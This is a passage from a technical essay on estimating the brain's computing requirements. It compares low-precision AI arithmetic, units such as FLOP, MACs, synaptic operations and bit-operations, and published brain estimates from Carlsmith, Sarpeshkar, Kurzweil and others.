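Current 4-bit training combines both methods. It uses 4-bit numbers as inputs to the large matrix multiplications, keeps the weights in higher precision, and rounds the gradients (the signals used to calculate weight updates) without bias. Unbiased rounding helps because errors in random directions tend to cancel over a long run, while a small error that always points the same way accumulates. Agrusa and colleagues obtained their largest single improvement from a more accurate unbiased method for gradients, together with better scales for other numbers. Removing bias from numbers other than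 the gradients brought no clear benefit. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also uses 4-bit numbers in attention and in the optimizer, which calculates the weight updates, but keeps the most sensitive attention products at 16 bits.

The size of a dendritic spine may likewise reflect only the coarse weight of a synapse. Slow chemical changes could accumulate many small signals before the synapse visibly grows, as a hidden weight does. Alternatively, a synapse could change strength at random with a low probability, as in stochastic rounding. Neither analogy is evidence about real synapses, but an estimate of the brain's computation that includes learning should allow for more bits per synapse or for random draws.

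*Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (2020) contrasts the 26 distinguishable synaptic strengths with the more than 4 billion values of a 32-bit weight, and raises the question of why the brain still learns stably. It proposes changing each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. This suits a format whose adjacent levels differ by a constant ratio, because a 10% change then crosses the same number of levels whether the weight is large or small.

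### The theory of few-bit synapses

Physicists studied low-precision synapses long before engineers quantized language models. They often use the perceptron, a single model neuron that outputs yes if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. They assign a random correct answer to each random input pattern and ask how many patterns the perceptron can learn per synapse.

A large perceptron with continuous weights can learn 2 patterns per synapse. Binary weights limit it to at most 1, because *N* binary weights have 2^*N* possible settings and each random pattern rules out about half of those that remain, leaving hardly any after *N* patterns. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated the actual limit as about 0.83. Reducing each weight from unlimited precision to a single bit therefore lowers the capacity by less than 60%.

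Weights that solve a task may exist without any practical way to find them. Most solutions for a binary perceptron are isolated, so a learning rule that changes a few weights at a time can't easily reach them. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues had earlier discovered rare regions where many solutions lie close together, which may make efficient learning possible. In *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), they extended the analysis to synapses with more levels and found that the advantage of extra precision rapidly vanishes after the first few bits.

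Their analysis concerns simple model neurons and random patterns. In 2012, Thomas Pfeil and colleagues studied a case closer to biology, testing whether 4-bit weights were enough for a brain-like chip whose synapses learn from the relative timing of spikes. Four bits were enough for a neuron to learn to detect synchronous inputs, but this was a single task in a small network, far simpler than a cortex.

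### From language models to brains

For an estimate aimed at task performance, these results suggest that Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits per synaptic event is higher than necessary. Networks with 4-bit weights write software and answer difficult science questions almost as well as their 16-bit versions. If some brain-sized network can match human abilities, its weights probably don't need more than 8 bits, and most could have fewer.

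The case for low precision is weaker for a model that copies a particular brain. BitNet works because it was trained with ternary weights from the start, whereas a copied brain would resemble the Llama model that engineers rounded after training. In the earlier example, rounding changed a neuron's firing probability from 71% to 13%, and the copying process would not correct this. A programmer could train the copy further until it performed well again, but its neurons might then no longer behave like the originals.

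If Kumar's result for heavily trained models applies to brains, how much rounding a copied brain would tolerate may also depend on the ratio of experience to synapses. That ratio is hard to estimate for a person because it depends on how much sensory input counts as training data. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a brain with 10^14 synapses has 100,000 of them for each second of life. But the senses take in at least a billion bits per second, or about 10,000 bits per synapse over the same period.

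Brains run continuously, so small rounding errors might build up over time. Results from language models are somewhat reassuring. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the 4-bit Nemotron 3.5 Super produced an average of about 138,000 tokens per task and got the same score as the 16-bit version. However, the model picks each token, a word or word fragment, from a fixed list, which discards small errors just as resetting an analog signal to the nearest allowed value does. Spikes are also all-or-nothing, but their timing is continuous, so timing errors could carry over from one cell to the next.

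Engineers also learned which layers need 16 bits by testing the networks. For Nemotron 3 Super, the search took less than two hours on eight processors. Nobody can yet test a brain this way, and an estimate that gives every synapse the same number of bits may be too high for most synapses and too low for a few important ones.

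## FLOP, multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bit-operations as units

A FLOP counts the same at 8 bits as at 32, so engineers also use units that reflect the bit width. Neuroscientists often count synaptic events without specifying any arithmetic. Depending on the unit, the same spike arrival can count as 1 or as more than 1,000.

### Exchange rates

A synaptic operation is the processing of one spike arriving at one synapse. This definition does not specify what a computer has to calculate when the spike arrives.

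Bit-operations measure how much work an arithmetic operation involves at a given bit width. Adding two *n*-bit integers counts as *n* bit-operations and multiplying them counts as *n*², which matches how digital adders and multipliers grow with bit width. A MAC therefore counts as *n*² + *n*. If the two numbers have different widths, the multiplication counts as the product of the widths. Some engineers leave out the addition when counting a MAC.

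An artificial network's connection usually needs a full MAC, because its input can take many values. A spike is either present or absent, so the program only has to add the weight:

| | FLOP | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike arrival (one addition) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Artificial connection (one MAC) | 2 | 20 | 72 | 272 | 1,056 |

*FLOP and bit-operations for one input*

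A MAC counts as two additions in FLOP, but as 9 additions in bit-operations at 8 bits and 33 at 32 bits. The choice of unit matters when several spikes represent one graded value. Sending a value as five spikes takes five additions, which is more FLOP than one MAC but fewer bit-operations at 8 bits.

These counts assume that the running sum is no wider than the weight. If the program keeps a 32-bit sum, every addition takes 32 bit-operations, even if the weight has only 4 bits. The counts also apply only to integers, because a floating-point adder needs extra circuitry to align the two numbers before adding them.

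The number of FLOP per synaptic operation depends on the model of the synapse. It is 1 for a simple addition. Sarpeshkar counts at least 50, with 40 for the time course of the current and 10 for learning, and Carlsmith allows up to 100. An estimate of 10^14 synaptic operations per second can therefore convert to between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

### How NeuroBench counts operations

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common way to measure brain-inspired algorithms and chips. Its "dense" count includes every connection each time the network runs. Its "effective" counts leave out connections whose weight or input is zero, and classify the rest as accumulates (one addition) if the input is yes-or-no, or multiply-accumulates (MACs) for any other input.

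One NeuroBench task is to recognise spoken words in one-second recordings. A conventional network processes the whole recording at once, with 7.85 million effective MACs. A spiking network processes it in 200 steps of 5 milliseconds, with 365,000 accumulates per step. Per run of the network, the spiking version seems to need about a twentieth as many operations. But it runs 200 times, so it needs 73 million accumulates for the whole recording. The comparison then depends on the unit:

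| Unit | Conventional | Spiking | Spiking ÷ conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | 7.9×10^6 | 7.3×10^7 | 9.3 |
| FLOP | 1.6×10^7 | 7.3×10^7 | 4.6 |
| Bit-operations, 8-bit integers | 5.7×10^8 | 5.8×10^8 | 1.03 |
| Bit-operations, 32-bit integers | 8.3×10^9 | 2.3×10^9 | 0.28 |

*Work for one recording*

The spiking network was also less accurate, identifying 93.5% of the words it had trained on, compared with 97.1% for the conventional one.

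The share of zeros in a network's outputs can be a poor guide to its effective operation count. In a network that detects cars and pedestrians, the effective count was 87% of the dense count, even though 63% of the neurons' outputs were zero, which alone would suggest about 37%. Yik and colleagues explain that some layers rescale the outputs before the weights apply, which turns zeros into other numbers, and that the neurons with the most zeros tend to have the fewest outgoing connections.

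For a brain, the dense count corresponds to a clock-driven simulation and the effective count to event-driven counting. Comparisons between brains and artificial networks often mix the two. Carlsmith uses an image classifier that takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, but points out that the figure would be lower if multiplications by zero were not counted, as he assumes for the brain. According to the chip maker Cerebras, 50% to 98% of multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted.

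NeuroBench's synaptic operations also exclude neuron updates. In a task that predicts a monkey's finger movements from brain recordings, a spiking network used 276 accumulates per step to match a conventional network that used 3,836 MACs. At 5 FLOP per update, updating 55 neurons would double the spiking network's total. Leaving out neuron updates can matter just as much when estimating a brain's operation count.

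### Memory traffic

A processor has to fetch a weight before it can add it. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025) counts memory accesses separately because they often use more energy than the arithmetic. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes a rule of thumb from earlier work that assigns three loads and one store to a MAC, and two loads and one store to an accumulate. Under this rule, replacing a MAC with an accumulate halves the FLOP but removes only a quarter of the memory accesses. In the word-recognition task, the spiking network would need seven times as many accesses as the conventional one.

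A brain simulation could easily have enough arithmetic and far too little memory. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, lists 80 gigabytes of main memory for Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, and a transfer rate of 3.3 terabytes per second. Nvidia rates the chip at about 2×10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 10^15 MACs. For 10^14 synapses with 8-bit weights and 10^14 spike arrivals per second, a simulation would need:

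- about a tenth of one H100 for the additions, if each addition occupies a circuit that could have performed a MAC;
- about 30 H100s to fetch one weight per arrival;
- 1,250 H100s to store the weights.

Companies that run language models reduce memory traffic by processing requests from many users in a batch, so that they load each weight once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as (*mb* + *k*)/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests, *k* the energy for loading the weights and *m* the energy that each request adds. If *k* is nine times *m*, a single request uses 10*m* per token and a batch of ten uses 1.9*m*, although the FLOP per token are the same. A simulation of a single brain has no other requests to share the loading energy with.

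### Speed and energy at different bit widths

Nvidia rates its B200 processor, a successor to the H100, at about 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 4.5×10^15 for 8-bit numbers and 9×10^15 for 4-bit numbers. At the chip's power limit of about 1,000 watts, these rates work out to roughly 440, 220 and 110 femtojoules per FLOP. Nvidia also advertises throughput figures twice as high, which assume that half the weights are zero.

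Halving the bit width therefore doubles the rated speed and halves the energy per operation. The bit-operations in a MAC fall faster, from 272 to 72 to 20. For this chip, FLOP counts understate the benefit of lower precision and bit-operation counts overstate it, probably because halving the width only halves the data the chip has to move.

Olin-Ammentorp compares such chips with the brain. He multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by the brain's 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey he uses fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed it.

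The comparison depends on the units used on both sides and on the assumed firing rate. Chip makers usually count a MAC as two operations, so a chip rated at 3.5 trillion operations per joule processes only 1.75 trillion connections per joule. If a synaptic operation counts as 50 FLOP, the brain's figure rises to between 175 and 1,750 trillion FLOP per joule. Using Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second would lower the brain's range to between 0.8 and 8 trillion synaptic operations per joule.

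In *Brain limits* (1989), Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation using synaptic operations. He started from the energy a nerve signal needs to travel one millimetre. He assumed that a signal crosses about one synapse per millimetre, because in the roughly 100 milliseconds it takes to recognise an image, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travel roughly 100 millimetres. He concluded that a 10-watt brain can perform at most 2×10^15 synaptic operations per second. That is 200 trillion per joule, well above Olin-Ammentorp's range, as expected for an upper limit.

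### Turning bits per second into operations

Several estimates of the brain's computing power start from how much information its signals carry. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10^17 bits per second, which he reported as roughly 10^17 operations per second. The unrounded figure would make sense as a count of bit-operations, since adding a 5-bit weight takes 5 of them, but it is five times too high as a count of additions.

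By contrast, Freitas's 1996 rule counts one bit per arriving spike and divides by 64, which treats one 64-bit operation as enough to process 64 spikes. But each spike adds a different weight to a neuron's total, and a 64-bit number holds only eight 8-bit weights, so one operation could replace at most eight additions.

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, estimated how much data tiny robots would have to transmit if they recorded the electrical activity at every synapse. They took published figures for the information in spike timing, which range from about 8 bits per spike at low firing rates to 3 at high ones, and multiplied by 3.5 because one study found that the precise shape of spikes conveyed several times as much information as their timing. This gave a total of 5.52×10^16 bits per second, or 12.8 bits per spike arrival.

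This is a poor basis for an operation count. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that thousands of synapses receive the same spikes, so their total counts the same information many times. If each spike reaches 5,000 synapses, the neurons produce only about 10^13 bits per second. The firing rates are also implausibly high, since their figures for the cerebral cortex imply an average of 18 spikes per second, far more than Lennie's energy budget allows.

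Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, again divide by the length of a computer's numbers. They calculate how many bits the brain stores and convert them with the formula

FLOP/s = stored bits / (3 × 64 × *T*)

The 3 stands for the two inputs and one output of an operation, 64 for the bits in each number, and *T* for the period of the brain's activity, set at 50 milliseconds. With 7.48×10^18 bytes of storage, the formula gives 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes the brain reads or writes its entire memory 20 times per second. The storage figure is also hard to believe, because it requires neurons to distinguish times as short as the Planck time, 5×10^−44 seconds. With the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues found, the formula would give 5×10^13 to 5×10^14 FLOP/s.

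Ma and Guo's other method counts about one FLOP per synapse per spike instead of bits. It gives up to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s because they use the highest rate at which a neuron could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives 9×10^12 to 9×10^14 FLOP/s.

Applied to the same 10^14 spike arrivals per second, the rules give very different numbers:

| Rule | Result per second |
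|---|---|
| One addition per arrival | 10^14 additions |
| Bostrom: 5 operations per arrival | 5×10^14 operations |
| Freitas: 1 bit per arrival, divided by 64 | 1.6×10^12 operations |
| Martins and colleagues: 12.8 bits per arrival | 1.3×10^15 bits |
| The same bits, divided by 3 × 64 as in Ma and Guo | 6.7×10^12 operations |

Bits per second are a suitable unit for the recording problem that Martins and colleagues posed, but not for counting additions.

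### An energy bound in bit-erasures

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, about 3×10^−21 joules at body temperature. Carlsmith calculates that a brain using 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7×10^21 bits per second. Converting this into a limit on FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases.

An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one. Unless the machine keeps a copy of an input, it loses at least 8 bits. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites a study of multiplier designs in which the most efficient erased 8*n*² bits per *n*-bit multiplication, or 512 at 8 bits. Ordinary chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, so a multiplier with 3,000 transistors might erase about 3,000 bits.

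| What counts as erased | Bits per 8-bit operation | Limit on operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| The lost input only | 8 | 9×10^20 |
| All erasures in an efficient multiplier | 512 | 10^19 |
| One bit per transistor | 3,000 | 2×10^18 |

The brain's energy supply is the same in every row. The 400-fold range comes from the choice of digital circuit.

None of these numbers sets an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain unless the brain's own operations resemble digital ones. Carlsmith explains why by extending his comparison with bridges. Suppose each brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge contains 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to copy it. But if it is made of steel, the amount of mortar is almost no help in estimating how many bricks would do the same job.

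Some computations erase no bits. For example, a machine can reverse a multiplication if it keeps one of the inputs, so it loses no information. Factoring a number into two primes needn't erase anything either, because the factors determine the number, but it can take an enormous number of FLOP. The bound therefore needs two further assumptions: that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

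The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both told Carlsmith they expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information, as when trillions of photons lead to a decision to dodge left or right. The brain also seems far too wasteful to be avoiding erasures. Erasing almost nothing would only benefit a computer with extraordinarily efficient parts, whereas a single cortical spike uses at least 10^10 times *kT*.

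Carlsmith finds the argument that the brain wastes energy stronger, but notes that it hardly depends on Landauer's principle. Paul Christiano, for example, was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 molecules of ATP to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain has at most 2×10^20 ATP molecules available per second, which would limit it to the equivalent of 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Even the lowest limit in the table is 2,000 times the upper end of the simple estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the energy limit is mainly evidence against proposals that treat each neuron as a very large network.

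### Which unit to use

FLOP/s is the practical unit for comparing a brain with AI systems, because developers report the computation for training and running their models in FLOP. The estimate should give the bit width and specify whether it counts operations on zeros. For conventional networks, MACs serve the same purpose and avoid confusion over whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two.

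Synaptic operations are better for comparing brains with one another or with event-driven chips. Their number depends only on the number of synapses and the firing rate, so a new model of the synapse doesn't change it. It excludes neuron updates, which need a separate count.

Bit-operations are useful for choosing a precision. According to the scaling law of Kumar and colleagues, a network with 4-bit weights needs 43% more FLOP than an equally good one with 16-bit weights. But if both networks use 16-bit activations, the multiplications in the 4-bit network take 64% fewer bit-operations.

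Whether a particular machine could run a brain model in real time depends at least as much on memory and communication as on operations per second. One communication benchmark measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of network links a computer can follow each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS, counting each spike arrival as one traversed link.

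Operation counts can also depend on how much memory the machine has. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's connections at every time step. A count of that program's operations would include this regeneration, which a computer with more memory could have skipped.

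## How each choice moves the estimate for a whole brain

The choices so far range from time steps to units, and one calculation can show how much each of them matters. It starts with 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike per second, and counts one addition per spike arrival:

10^14 synapses × 1 arrival per second × 1 addition = 10^14 FLOP/s

This leaves out neuron updates and learning, and it counts nothing at a synapse between arrivals.

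### One change at a time

Each row of the table changes one choice and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. The largest effects come first.

| Change | Total per second | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.2×10^17 FLOP | × 1,200 |
| Update every synapse each millisecond | 10^17 FLOP | × 1,000 |
| 100 operations per arrival | 10^16 FLOP | × 100 |
| 40 operations per arrival | 4×10^15 FLOP | × 40 |
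| 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14 | 10^15 FLOP | × 10 |
| 0.1 spikes per second instead of 1 | 10^13 FLOP | ÷ 10 |
| Tenfold discount for redundant neurons | 10^13 FLOP | ÷ 10 |
| Bit-operations with 8-bit weights | 8×10^14 bit-operations | × 8 |
| Add leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, updated every 1 ms | 6×10^14 FLOP | × 6 |
| Bit-operations with 4-bit weights | 4×10^14 bit-operations | × 4 |
| Successful releases only, release probability 0.25 | 2.5×10^13 FLOP | ÷ 4 |
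| A random draw at every arrival | 3 to 4×10^14 operations | × 3 to 4 |

The two largest effects both come from computing at every time step. Carlsmith says his decision to count spike arrivals instead of time steps "is doing a lot of work" in his estimate. The thousandfold effect also depends on the firing rate, and would be only tenfold at the 100 spikes per second used in some older estimates.

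Shorter steps would raise the totals further. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. If every synapse needed steps that short, the total would be 10^19 FLOP/s. Simple numerical methods can need steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. Steps of that length would require 5×10^17 FLOP/s for the neurons alone. But Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist whose simulated networks recognise digits and complete number sequences, typically uses 1-millisecond steps.

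A program might also update neurons less often. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that the program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then compute all the output spikes for that period. Sarpeshkar went further in his 2010 estimate and counted 1,200 FLOP for a firing decision only when a neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons firing once per second, that is 1.2×10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the Hodgkin–Huxley figure in the table.

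The number of operations per arrival depends largely on how the brain learns. Carlsmith gives tentative figures for several methods. A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation of a network that doesn't learn. A model in which several variables interact at each synapse on different timescales might multiply that computation by 2 to 30. None of these methods would need 100 FLOP per arrival if the rest of the synapse's computation took only one or two.

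Release failures, random draws and bit widths each change the estimate by less than the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses does. The rows for bit-operations express the original 10^14 additions in another unit, not extra work.

### Changes that cannot be multiplied

The number of synapses, the firing rate and the operations per spike arrival are separate quantities, so they can be multiplied. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike arrival, the product ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's range. Results near either end are unlikely because all three quantities would have to be near their minimums or all near their maximums. If each quantity were independently and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results would lie between 7×10^13 and 1.4×10^16 FLOP/s.

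Many other changes overlap:

| Changes combined | Multiplying the effects | Calculating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Successful releases only, tenfold redundancy discount | 2.5×10^12 | 10^13 |
| Successful releases only, random draws | 0.75 to 1×10^14 | 3 to 4×10^14 |
| 1-ms steps at every synapse, 0.1 spikes per second | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 1-ms steps at every synapse, 40 operations for the time course | 4×10^18 | 2×10^17 |
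| 40 operations per arrival, 8-bit bit-operations | 3.2×10^16 | 2.6×10^17 |

*Operations per second, except for the last row, which gives bit-operations per second*

The first row counts the same noise twice. Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal, and each contacts a receiving neuron through a synapse with one release site and a release probability of 0.25. When all ten fire, an average of 2.5 packets of transmitter reach the receiving neuron. A program that merges the ten neurons replaces ten additions with one, which adds the effect of 2.5 packets. That number already includes the release failures, so dividing the operation count by four to account for them would count only a quarter of an addition, although the program always performs a whole one.

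The two discounts also rest on the same argument. The brain may need several copies of a signal partly because synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter. Averaging over ten such synapses lowers the coefficient of variation from 1.73 to 0.55. A reliable computer doesn't need this averaging, and the redundancy discount already accounts for that.

Merging neurons also increases the number of bits each variable needs. Averaging ten neurons with independent noise adds 1.7 bits, so a signal with 4 effective bits per neuron needs about 6 after merging. At 6 bit-operations per addition, the total falls from 4×10^14 to 6×10^13 bit-operations per second, a reduction of less than sevenfold.

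Even that assumes the ten neurons always fire together. If the number that fire varies, the merged signal is a graded value, and the program has to multiply it by a weight. A 6-bit MAC takes 42 bit-operations, which brings the total to 4.2×10^14, slightly more than before the merger. Merging still cuts the FLOP count fivefold if the program updates each merged connection once per second, but more frequent updates can cancel that reduction, as with the larger groups earlier.

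The remaining rows have simpler explanations. A program must draw random numbers to determine which releases fail before it can skip them. A clock-driven simulation updates a silent synapse as often as an active one, so a lower firing rate doesn't reduce the operation count. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP probably represent two multiplications in each of 20 time steps, so a program that updates a synapse every millisecond needs only two multiplications per update. If those 40 operations are multiplications, each takes 64 bit-operations at 8 bits, while an addition takes 8.

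The allowance of 100 FLOP per arrival is also hard to combine with separate counts for other processes at the synapse. It already includes the time course of the current and random release, so adding FLOP for random draws would count them twice.

Costs from different parts of a model add up instead of multiplying. For the same 10^14 synapses at one spike per second, a fairly complete simple model needs:

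- 10^14 FLOP/s to add the weights;
- 6 to 8×10^14 for short-term plasticity, using the approximation that shares decay factors within an axon;
- 3 to 5×10^14 for a Hebbian rule that updates each synapse at every arrival;
- 8×10^14 for the decay of synaptic currents, with two shared variables per neuron;
- 5×10^14 for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

The sum is about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, or 25 FLOP per arrival. Random draws would add about a tenth. Ten times as many synapses would raise the total about fivefold, to 1.3×10^16, because half of the original sum comes from the neurons.

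This suggests that one FLOP per arrival is too low for a model that learns and updates its neurons, and that 100 is more than needed if simple rules are enough. It leaves out the nonlinear effects in dendrites, and it isn't a minimum for matching human abilities.

### Where published estimates fall

According to Carlsmith, estimates that count spike arrivals differ mainly in synapse counts and firing rates rather than in method. Their agreement is weak evidence, since a flaw in the method would affect them all. The physicist Max Tegmark suggested 10^15 FLOP/s in 2017, based on 10^15 connections and one spike per second. In 1989 Ralph Merkle got 10^16 synaptic operations per second from the same number of synapses at 10 spikes per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections in 1999 but allowed each one 200 calculations per second, which gives 2×10^16.

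Sarpeshkar's two estimates show how the number of operations counted per arrival affects the total. In 1997 he assumed 2.4×10^14 synapses in "each cortex" and an average of 7.5 spikes per second. That gives 1.8×10^15 arrivals per second, and his total of 3.6×10^15 operations is twice that, presumably because he counted both halves of the cortex. In 2010 he used 2.4×10^14 synapses for the whole brain and 5 spikes per second, which gives 1.2×10^15 arrivals per second, a third of the doubled 1997 figure. But he counted about 50 FLOP for each arrival, so the total rose to 6×10^16 FLOP/s. At one spike per second, the 2010 total would be 1.2×10^16 FLOP/s, and at the 0.16 that Lennie calculated for the cortex, it would be 1.9×10^15.

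Kurzweil's 2005 upper estimate allows even more per arrival. It charges 1,000 calculations to cover interactions within dendrites and reaches 10^19 per second.

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom instead listed requirements by level of detail. They give 10^15 FLOP/s for simulating neuron populations, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for the brain's metabolism, 10^27 for the states of its protein complexes, and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith doubts the figure for spiking neurons. Elsewhere in their list, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the number of components by the operations and time steps each needs. For 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 FLOP per step at 1,000 steps per second, that method gives 10^19 FLOP/s, not 10^18.

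In the table, the last column recalculates each estimate with 10^14 synapses and one spike per second but keeps its other choices:

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Published total | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | 10^14 |
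| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 4.8×10^14 | 7.5 | 1 | 3.6×10^15 | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6×10^16 | 5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | about 100 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^15 | 1,000 time steps | 10 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 | 10^16 |

The first four estimates differ by up to a factor of 20 as published but are identical when calculated with the same inputs. The rest still differ by a factor of 10,000 because they are based on different assumptions about what a synapse has to compute and how often.

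In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, participants favoured a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolism. The roadmap's figures for that range span a factor of ten million, and the participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

Carlsmith also attaches rough probabilities to his ranges:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% |
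| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| More than 10^21 | 5% |

These probabilities, with a median of around 10^15 FLOP/s, apply to a model that has a separate unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. Such a model can't merge redundant neurons, so a reader could apply a redundancy discount to the median without counting it twice. The discount can't be applied in the same way to his broader judgement that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match human task performance by any method, because that judgement already allows for such shortcuts.

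His guess that 8 bits are enough doesn't change any of these figures, since an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP. It matters only for choosing a machine to perform the operations.

### One operation per arrival or ten

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Jacob Cannell argued online about how much power a computer would need to simulate a brain. Byrnes took Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed the hardware performs 5×10^9 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the computer would need 200 kilowatts, or about $20 of electricity per hour.

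Cannell replied that the figure was about a thousand times too high. He estimated 10^14 operations per second, based on 10^14 synapses at about one spike per second, and thought floating-point arithmetic was unnecessary. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform over 10^15 low-precision integer operations per second on 250 watts. By Cannell's figures, the simulation would need a tenth of one chip and about 25 watts.

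The gap between 200 kilowatts and 25 watts is a factor of 8,000. A factor of 10 comes from the operations per arrival. About a factor of two comes from the choice between integers and floating-point numbers, because the A100 is roughly half as fast with floating-point numbers. The remaining factor of 400 comes from the hardware. Byrnes took his efficiency figure from a list of supercomputers, which perform general calculations, whereas the A100 reaches its peak only when multiplying large matrices. He accepted that the chip was the better comparison and added a note to his text.

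The two didn't fully agree on the number of operations per arrival. Cannell thought the upper allowance of 100 FLOP was poorly justified because it rests mostly on one unusual expert estimate, Sarpeshkar's, plus padding. Byrnes suspected that even one operation was too many once programmers had adapted the algorithm to silicon, but he was willing to use the published median in the meantime. Cannell is right about the padding, but his single operation is enough only if the model needs almost no arithmetic for neuron updates, short-term plasticity and learning, which together make up most of the 25 FLOP in the sum above.

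In a later discussion, Byrnes called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI, and noted that the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, offers nearly that much. This time Cannell argued for a higher number. The card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrices, which include a zero for every pair of neurons that could be connected but isn't. Cannell put the number of entries at 10^15 or more, and using each one 100 times per second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

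Cannell still accepted 10^14 spike arrivals per second. The thousandfold increase came from counting the operations the chip would perform instead of the spikes the synapses receive. He added that fetching one byte per arrival, or 10^14 bytes per second, would require about 100 such cards.

### Using the figure without the conversion

Two recent papers each use a single total from this literature in their own calculations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses 10^15 FLOP/s, and Sharma uses 10^16 from a range of 10^15 to 10^17.

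A reader who sees only "10^15 FLOP/s" can't tell whether it stands for 10^15 synapses with one addition per arriving spike or 10^14 synapses with ten operations per spike. With 8-bit weights, the first brain needs 1,000 terabytes of memory and the second needs 100. The reader also can't correct the figure when new measurements appear. A lower firing rate would reduce both operation counts in proportion but leave a clock-driven estimate unchanged.

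The brain's operation count matters more to some arguments than to others. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* forecasts the number of AI systems with mind-like traits in two ways, from consumer demand and from the supply of chips. Only the supply forecast depends on the operation count, because it converts computing capacity into a number of minds. If each mind needs 10^17 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, the same chips would support a hundredth as many. The paper's conclusion that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds would be less secure at the higher figure.

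For Sharma, the brain's operation count is the unit of measurement. The paper estimates that the world's data centres could perform 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s of machine-learning work in 2024, and divides by the figure for one brain:

| FLOP/s for one brain | Brain-equivalents in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 10^14, the worked calculation | 18 to 110 million |
| 10^15, as for digital minds | 1.8 to 11 million |
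| 10^16, Sharma's central value | 180,000 to 1.1 million |
| 10^17 | 18,000 to 110,000 |

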